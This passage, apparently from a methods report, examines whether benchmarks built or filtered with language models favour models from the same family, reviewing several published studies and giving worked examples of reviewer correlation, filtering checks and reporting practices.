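A third test, the best controlled of the three, dealt with both problems and found no advantage for any family. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it in *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese benchmark of how safely models respond to unethical medical requests. For each of three families, they compared scores on 300 test conversations written by the family's own model and 300 written by other models. They subtracted each model's and each conversation's average score to remove differences in strength and difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference between the two sets (−0.05 and −0.09 on a scale from 1 to 10), but Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that Claude had written, far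 more than chance would explain. The test measured safety, where familiarity may work differently than it does in programming.

### Scores before and after a filter

The covariance formula suggests testing for a tilt by scoring the same models on the pool before and after the filter and checking whether the gap between them changes. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. DeepSeek-V3 turned code from Stack-Edu into complete solutions and wrote the test inputs and problem descriptions. Two models from the same family then filtered the problems. A small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, tried each problem ten times, and the team discarded those it solved every time. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the remaining problems and rejected those whose tests didn't match the description.

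For 3,600 problems in six languages, the team recorded the percentage that five models solved at each stage:

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

The critic stage, which is the most like a quality filter, changed no model's rank. The two DeepSeek models averaged 2.7 points behind Gemini and o3 before it and 2.9 points behind after it. If Qwen is also counted as a rival, the DeepSeek models instead gained 0.4 points relative to their rivals. DeepSeek-R1, which served as the critic, gained more than any other model, but only about half a point more than the average for Gemini and o3.

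These differences could be due to chance. The rise in Qwen's score implies that the critic removed at least a fifth of the remaining problems. If two models disagree on a quarter of the problems, removing a fifth at random can easily change the gap between their scores by a point. The table is therefore evidence against a tilt of several points, but not against a small one. Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models slightly, with minimal impact.

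This is the most direct evidence available on a code benchmark, and it is a null result. Its main limitation is that DeepSeek-V3 was used in producing every problem before the scores in the table's first column were measured, so those scores already include any advantage from that. The critic also checked whether tests and descriptions matched, which leaves less room for taste than a rubric for readable, well-organised code.

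JMedEthicBench filtered 3,350 unethical requests using five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the models refused. If models in the same family refuse the same requests, the filter should favour those five families. To check, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from those families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2).

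The 15 models from the five families scored about 1.1 points higher out of 10 than the three outsiders, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 2.11, but a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.30). Only the Claude and GPT models were well ahead, averaging 8.8 against 6.2 for the outsiders. Qwen averaged 6.3, Gemini 5.7 and DeepSeek 5.6. If the filter had greatly raised the scores of all five families, more of them would probably have come out ahead, and Claude and GPT models may just be safer. But the team acknowledges that three outsiders are too few to settle the matter. Final scores also can't separate a family's strength from the filter's effect on its score. Separating the two would require testing the models on the 1,415 rejected requests as well.

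Another way to test for a tilt is to build the data again with a different model. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *SCI2POL*, did this for a benchmark on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. One of its tasks asks whether a paper supports a given claim. OpenAI's o3 had written 850 such claims from 85 papers, and the team had DeepSeek-R1 produce another version:

| Model under test | Claims written by o3 | Claims written by DeepSeek-R1 |
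|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 89.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 came first both times, and Wu and colleagues conclude that circularity doesn't affect their benchmark. The unchanged order is weak support for that, because a tilt can widen or narrow the gap between models without reversing their order. DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4o by 0.4 points on claims written by o3 and by 2.1 points on claims written by DeepSeek-R1, its relative. A family advantage would widen the lead in this way, but the margin of error on the change is about 3.4 points, and scores near 99% on o3's claims left little room for a gap. GPT-4o also made 35% more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on o3's claims but only 19% more on DeepSeek-R1's, which is the opposite of what a family advantage would produce. The experiment found no clear effect, but it could have missed a moderate one.

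The team also replaced o3 with MiniMax-M2, a model from a different developer, as the author of reference texts for two writing tasks. The order of the three tested models stayed the same, and no score changed by more than about a point. This test is relevant to bias introduced through reference code, but it was weak because a model had written only 20 of the 85 references in each task, and human experts had written the rest. If sharing a family with the author had raised a model's score by 5 points on those 20, its overall score would have risen by only 1.2, about as much as the uncertainty in the scores.

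### Removing what a model can solve

Benchmark builders often use a model to remove easy tasks as well as bad ones. Removing the easy tasks disadvantages the filtering model, because it drops tasks that model solves and keeps tasks it fails. It also disadvantages related models that succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Suppose a filtering model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the team discards those 50. Model A, from the same family, and model B, which is unrelated, each solve 60 of the original 100. A's successes overlap more with the filtering model's, so A solves 45 of the discarded tasks and B solves 35. On the 50 tasks that remain, A solves 15 (30%) and B solves 25 (50%), a 20-point gap between models that scored the same on the full set.

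The clearest measurement comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that includes a grammar test in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The team then chose 100 sentences per language from those that passed a check by other linguists, giving priority to the ones that the most models had misjudged.

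To measure the penalty, the team scored all the models again on the sentences that would have qualified if a given family's model had not been on the panel. The score is the correlation between a model's verdicts and the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relative to the rest of the field, Meta's models gained 0.11, and those from DeepSeek and xAI each gained 0.07. These are large differences, since the best score of any model on this task was only 0.36. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 also scored lower because Grok 4.1 Fast was on the panel, although neither had helped to choose the sentences.

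Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so a panel model doesn't always hurt its family's results. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is much older than OpenAI's leading models and may no longer make the same mistakes. Burkert and colleagues had kept the strongest models off the panel to avoid building a test around those models' particular weaknesses.

Of the evidence on selection, this most strongly suggests that models in the same family share enough successes and failures for a filter to change their scores. But it concerns grammar, and the filter used each panel model's actual verdict on every sentence. A quality score predicts much less well what a model's relatives can solve, so the same overlap would produce a smaller tilt.

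The removal of easy problems from AutoCodeBench fits this pattern less closely. DeepSeek-V3 fell from third place to fourth, behind o3, and the two DeepSeek models lost 20.8 points on average, compared with 19.1 for Gemini and o3. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which isn't related to the filtering model, lost 22.8, more than any of them. It and DeepSeek-V3 are the only two models in the table that don't reason at length before answering. They may have lost the most because their scores depended on the same kinds of easy problem as the small filtering model's, regardless of who developed them.

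A team can also base the selection on all the models under test, which spreads the penalty among them. For a shorter version called AutoCodeBench-Lite, Chou and colleagues discarded problems with fewer than two correct solutions across all the models tested, then kept the 1,586 remaining problems with the fewest correct solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had tied at 51.1% on the full benchmark, but o3 led by 63.2% to 62.0% on the short version. The change is small and may be chance, but it can be explained without any family preference.

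Chou and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model to remove the easy problems partly to offset any advantage the rest of their process might give DeepSeek. The two effects cancel only if they are the same size. Removing the easy problems moved the gap between the DeepSeek models and the other two, Gemini and o3, by about 1.8 points against DeepSeek, and the critic's filtering reversed almost none of that. Whether the final benchmark is fair to DeepSeek therefore depends on how much its models gained from DeepSeek-V3's part in writing the problems. The team could have measured that gain only with a comparable set of problems written by people.

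## Designs that reduce circularity, and how to check that they worked

### A reviewer from an untested family

The simplest safeguard is to choose a reviewer model from a family that won't be tested. For example, a team could filter projects with a Claude model and test only models from other developers, so that any bias the reviewer has toward its own family can't help a tested model. The benchmark would then have no results for Claude models, which is a serious gap in a benchmark of leading models.

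The alternative is to test every leading family and filter with another model, usually a weaker one. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for high-stakes uses such as criminal justice, recommends a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the text, with a reasoning level at least as high. It asks teams to record any exception, since cost or availability may rule out such a judge. To follow this recommendation, a filter would need a reviewer that is unrelated to the models under test and at least as capable. No such model exists when the test includes the best model of every family.

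Using a reviewer from a different developer is also a weak guarantee of independent errors. Developers train on one another's outputs, and their models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaged 0.39 for models from different families and 0.44 for models from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

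Mistakes that every model family shares make the filter worse, but they are less of a concern for circularity because they don't favor one family over another. The filter can favor a family only if models from the same family share more mistakes than models from different families do, and here the difference was only 0.05. It was 0.11 when the models chose the better of two answers. Neither task involved scoring code quality, so the difference in a filter could be larger or smaller.

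### Leaving out the tested model's relatives

When grading a model, a team that uses several judges can drop the ones related to that model. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) did this with a panel of judges from different developers. The rankings stayed the same, and no model's score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This test was easy to pass. In one of the rankings, the three models scored 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843, so the order would have stayed the same even if two adjacent scores had each moved 0.016 towards the other. Models with closer scores would be a harder test.

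Dropping judges can also create unfairness if some are harsher than others. Suppose three judges typically give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to answers of the same quality. A model related to the harshest judge would average 0.85 from the other two, while an equally good model related to the most lenient judge would average 0.75. The team has to correct for severity before it drops any judge.

The method doesn't transfer directly to filtering. A grading panel can differ from model to model because each model's answers are graded separately, but a filter produces one set of tasks that every model has to attempt. If models A and B took different tests, each chosen without using related models, their scores wouldn't be comparable.

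One way around this is to compare two models at a time. With reviewers from five model families, the team could compare models A and B on the projects chosen by the three families that neither belongs to. It would have to run the models on every project that any such group of three selects. The results might also form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each comparison uses a different set of tasks.

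The team could instead rank the candidates separately with a reviewer from each tested model family and average the ranks. If each reviewer is equally biased towards models from its own family, the biases cancel out among those families. But a model from a smaller developer with no reviewer on the panel would be at a disadvantage.

### Unanimous committees

A committee can also require every member to approve, as *SWE-rebench V2* does with its three models. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied how the results of this rule change as the committee grows. They had six open models each write a database query for each of 82 requests, which gave 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases. The same six models then judged the queries without running them, in every possible committee of one to six members.

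Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but somewhat fewer wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more of the correct ones. The choice of models mattered at every committee size. Committees with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best, and those with weaker models were more often near the bottom.

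Ullah and Serwadda also looked at models judging their own queries. CodeLlama 34B could not tell its correct queries from its wrong ones at all, while some pairs that included a strong model judged that model's queries almost perfectly. But five of the six models answered nearly every request correctly, so there were few wrong queries to catch, and many of them probably came from CodeLlama. The results for strong models judging themselves therefore depend on a few mistakes.

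When a committee must approve every task unanimously, any reviewer can wrongly remove tasks that other models in its family would have failed. If reviewers from three tested families all do this, the advantages may roughly cancel when those families are compared with each other, but models from other families don't get the same help.

### What another reviewer adds

The benefit of a larger committee depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If three reviewers err independently, all three accept a bad project 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

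Now suppose the reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among bad projects and also among good projects. In the model of correlated votes that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses, the first reviewer still accepts a bad project 30% of the time. If it does, the second accepts the project 65% of the time, and if both do, the third accepts it 77% of the time. All three accept about 15% of the bad projects (0.30 × 0.65 × 0.77). The same calculation for good projects gives 67%, compared with 51% for independent reviewers.

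| Who has to accept | Good projects kept | Bad projects kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 144 | 126 | 53% | 80% |
| Three with independent errors | 92 | 11 | 89% | 51% |
| Three with a correlation of 0.5 | 121 | 63 | 66% | 67% |

The correlated committee keeps more good projects, but it lets through more than five times as many bad ones as the independent committee. A team that assumed independence would expect 89% precision and get 66%.

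A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation:

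effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/r, which is about 1.8 here. The nine models Kohli tested were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy.

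Asking the same model again adds even less. On one test set, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent, but the most independent panel isn't always the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

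Some teams give more weight to judges that usually agree with the rest, so that bad judges count for less. Apartsin and Aperstein found that this worked even when they added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four competent ones. It failed when they added five bad judges that shared the same error, because those five became the apparent consensus, received all the weight and inverted the ranking. If most reviewer models favour heavily commented code, the same method would give less weight to the one that doesn't.

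Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their experiments, to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule. The choice of rule may make little difference. They searched 11 factuality and code settings for a case where a rule that corrects for correlation would help, and none met their criteria.

### Grading by running the code

Running the submitted code can replace a language model as the grader. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with the AI evaluation organisation METR, models rebuild 25 existing programs, including command-line utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The model being tested can't see the original source code or use the internet. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests it never sees.

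No judge's taste can affect such a score, but exact matching is strict. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which still counts as a failure. Tests also can't measure whether the new code is readable. The method can be expensive too. One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days.

Exact grading does not correct for how the programs were chosen. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, so each program accounts for nearly 7% of a model's score, whether a person or a reviewer model picked it.

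The original programs may also have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that they showed signs of having memorised. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

### Narrower questions and separate roles

Another approach is to give the reviewer model less to judge. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions about time series, such as heart recordings and share prices. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the question templates. GPT-4o then checked only whether each template was relevant, required the data to answer, and was clearly worded.

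These questions depend less on a model's preferences than "How good is this code?" does. A code filter could ask whether a project is mostly generated files or whether its README explains how to run it. But such checks can't identify well-written code, which is the main purpose of a quality filter. Some also depend on the model's ability, because a question can seem unclear to a model that doesn't understand it.

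Gwiazda and colleagues also gave the main roles to different model families. Claude had written the templates, so they tested no Anthropic models. However, they tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, which had checked the templates. They had also had GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini each answer three sample questions per template, and discarded any template on which GPT-4o mini did better.

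They argue that the rule doesn't affect the ranking of other models. But it removes templates on which GPT-4o did badly, so it could raise GPT-4o's score and those of models with similar strengths. In the final results, GPT-5 averaged 51.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.0%. A very small bias could explain that gap, and so could chance, since there were only 857 questions. Testing the models on the discarded templates as well would show how much the rule matters.

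The team tested whether it mattered which model wrote the templates by using DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of Claude. A panel of models gave both sets of questions similar quality scores. But two equally good sets of questions can still favour different models, and that would show up only in the test-takers' scores.

### Decisions and audits by people

People can make the final decision on every project that the filter keeps. If it keeps 150 of the 600 projects in the pool and each review takes an hour, that is 150 hours of work. But the model alone would still have excluded the other 450.

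An audit should include rejected projects. The team could draw 50 kept and 50 rejected projects at random, shuffle them, and hide the scores and decisions from the human reviewers. This takes 100 hours and lets the team estimate how many bad projects the filter kept and how many good ones it rejected. The reviewers should also note each project's type and any sign that AI wrote it, since all the reviewer models may be biased toward AI-written code.

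Human reviewers share tastes too, but they seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. This advantage shrinks if the human reviewers consult a language model first.

### Filtering the same pool twice

None of these safeguards guarantees a neutral set of tasks, so a team should check the result. The most direct check is to filter the same pool again with the same rubric but a reviewer model from another family, and see whether the ranking changes.

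The second reviewer should keep the same number of projects as the first, even if that requires a different threshold. *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Its benchmark, PULSE, tests how well AI systems keep track of company projects. Fixed rules grade 16 of PULSE's 18 question types, and a GPT model helps grade the other two.

To check for family bias, they regraded a sample of those two types with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On summaries of a project's progress, Claude scored all five sets of answers 9.2 to 15.3 points lower out of 100 than the GPT judge had, but ranked them in the same order. With a pass mark of 50, two sets would have passed under the GPT judge and only one under Claude. Changing the reviewer can also change how many projects pass a fixed threshold without changing which ones rank highest.

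The judges also showed no sign of favoring their own model family. The GPT judge put the one set of answers written by a Claude model 18.2 points ahead of a basic GPT agent's answers, and the Claude judge put it 12.2 points ahead. But the summaries came from only 28 questions, so a small preference could have gone undetected.

Suppose two reviewers from different model families each keep 150 projects from the pool of 600, and 105 of these are the same, an overlap of 70%. Two random selections of that size would share about 38. The team should also run the first reviewer twice. If its two runs share only 120 projects, much of the disagreement between the two reviewers is random variation between runs.

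Next, the team turns all 195 selected projects into tasks and runs the models on them. Suppose model A is related to the first reviewer and model B to neither:

| Tasks | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by both reviewers | 105 | 63 | 60 | 2.9 |
| Kept only by the first | 45 | 28 | 23 | 11.1 |
| Kept only by the second | 45 | 23 | 27 | −8.9 |

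On the first reviewer's 150 tasks, A leads by 5.3 points. On the second reviewer's, B leads by 0.7. The shared tasks contribute equally to both results, so the change depends only on the unshared ones:

change in lead = (1 − overlap) × (lead on first-only tasks − lead on second-only tasks)

Here the lead changes by 0.3 × (11.1 + 8.9), or 6 points. A high overlap therefore limits how much the choice of reviewer can change the lead. With 95% overlap, the same difference between the unshared tasks would change it by only 1 point.

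The 6-point change could still be due to chance. If the two models get different results on 30% of the tasks, the margin of error on that change is about 7 points either way. A pool four times as large would halve that margin. With a small pool, the check can rule out a large bias but not a moderate one.

Even a clear change wouldn't prove that the first reviewer favours its own model family, because its choices may be better. To check, human reviewers should read the 90 unshared projects without knowing which model kept each one. If about the same share of each model's projects are good, A's lead comes from the choice of reviewer. If the first reviewer's projects are much better, the team should compare A and B again using only the good projects from both groups.

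The team should also repeat the comparison at several thresholds, for example by keeping the top 100 and the top 200 projects. A bias in the filter usually grows as the filter becomes stricter. If A's lead grows as the first reviewer's threshold rises but not as the second's does, that is further evidence that the first reviewer favors A.

It helps if the second reviewer is unrelated to any model under test. If it belonged to B's family, the team couldn't tell whether the first reviewer had favoured A or the second had favoured B. When no unrelated reviewer is available, a third from another family can help settle the question. But two reviewers that share a preference will agree, so this check can't replace the human audit of rejected projects.

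### What to publish

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if they know how the filter worked. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. They cover the model's family, version and settings, the date of use, the full prompt, and how the team computed the final score. They also cover which other models and prompts the team tried, how it tested the judge, and what the criteria miss.

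The date and version matter because a developer can change or withdraw a model without notice. A list of rejected prompts and models shows readers how many chances the team had to pick a filter that gave the results it wanted. Chehbouni and colleagues also suggest running a small pilot that includes hard cases and reporting its results. For a filter, the hard cases would include projects near the threshold and good projects with untidy code.

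*MERCI Cards* also reports the gap between the model's score and the human score on each criterion. If a reviewer model matches people on modularity but overrates readability, a single agreement figure would hide that difference.

Chehbouni and colleagues designed their questions for judges in general, so a filter needs a few more items:

- the score of every candidate, including rejected ones, with a link to the exact version of the code
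- any models under test that come from the reviewer's developer or are known to have trained on its outputs
- the precision and recall of the filter against human labels, with the number of labels and how often the human reviewers agreed
- the overlap with a second reviewer's selection, and each model's results on the shared and unshared tasks

The scores of rejected candidates are easy to leave out, but without them nobody else can try a different threshold or find out what the filter removed. If the tasks are published, future models may be trained on them. As a compromise, Epoch AI released 22 of its 25 programs and kept three private.
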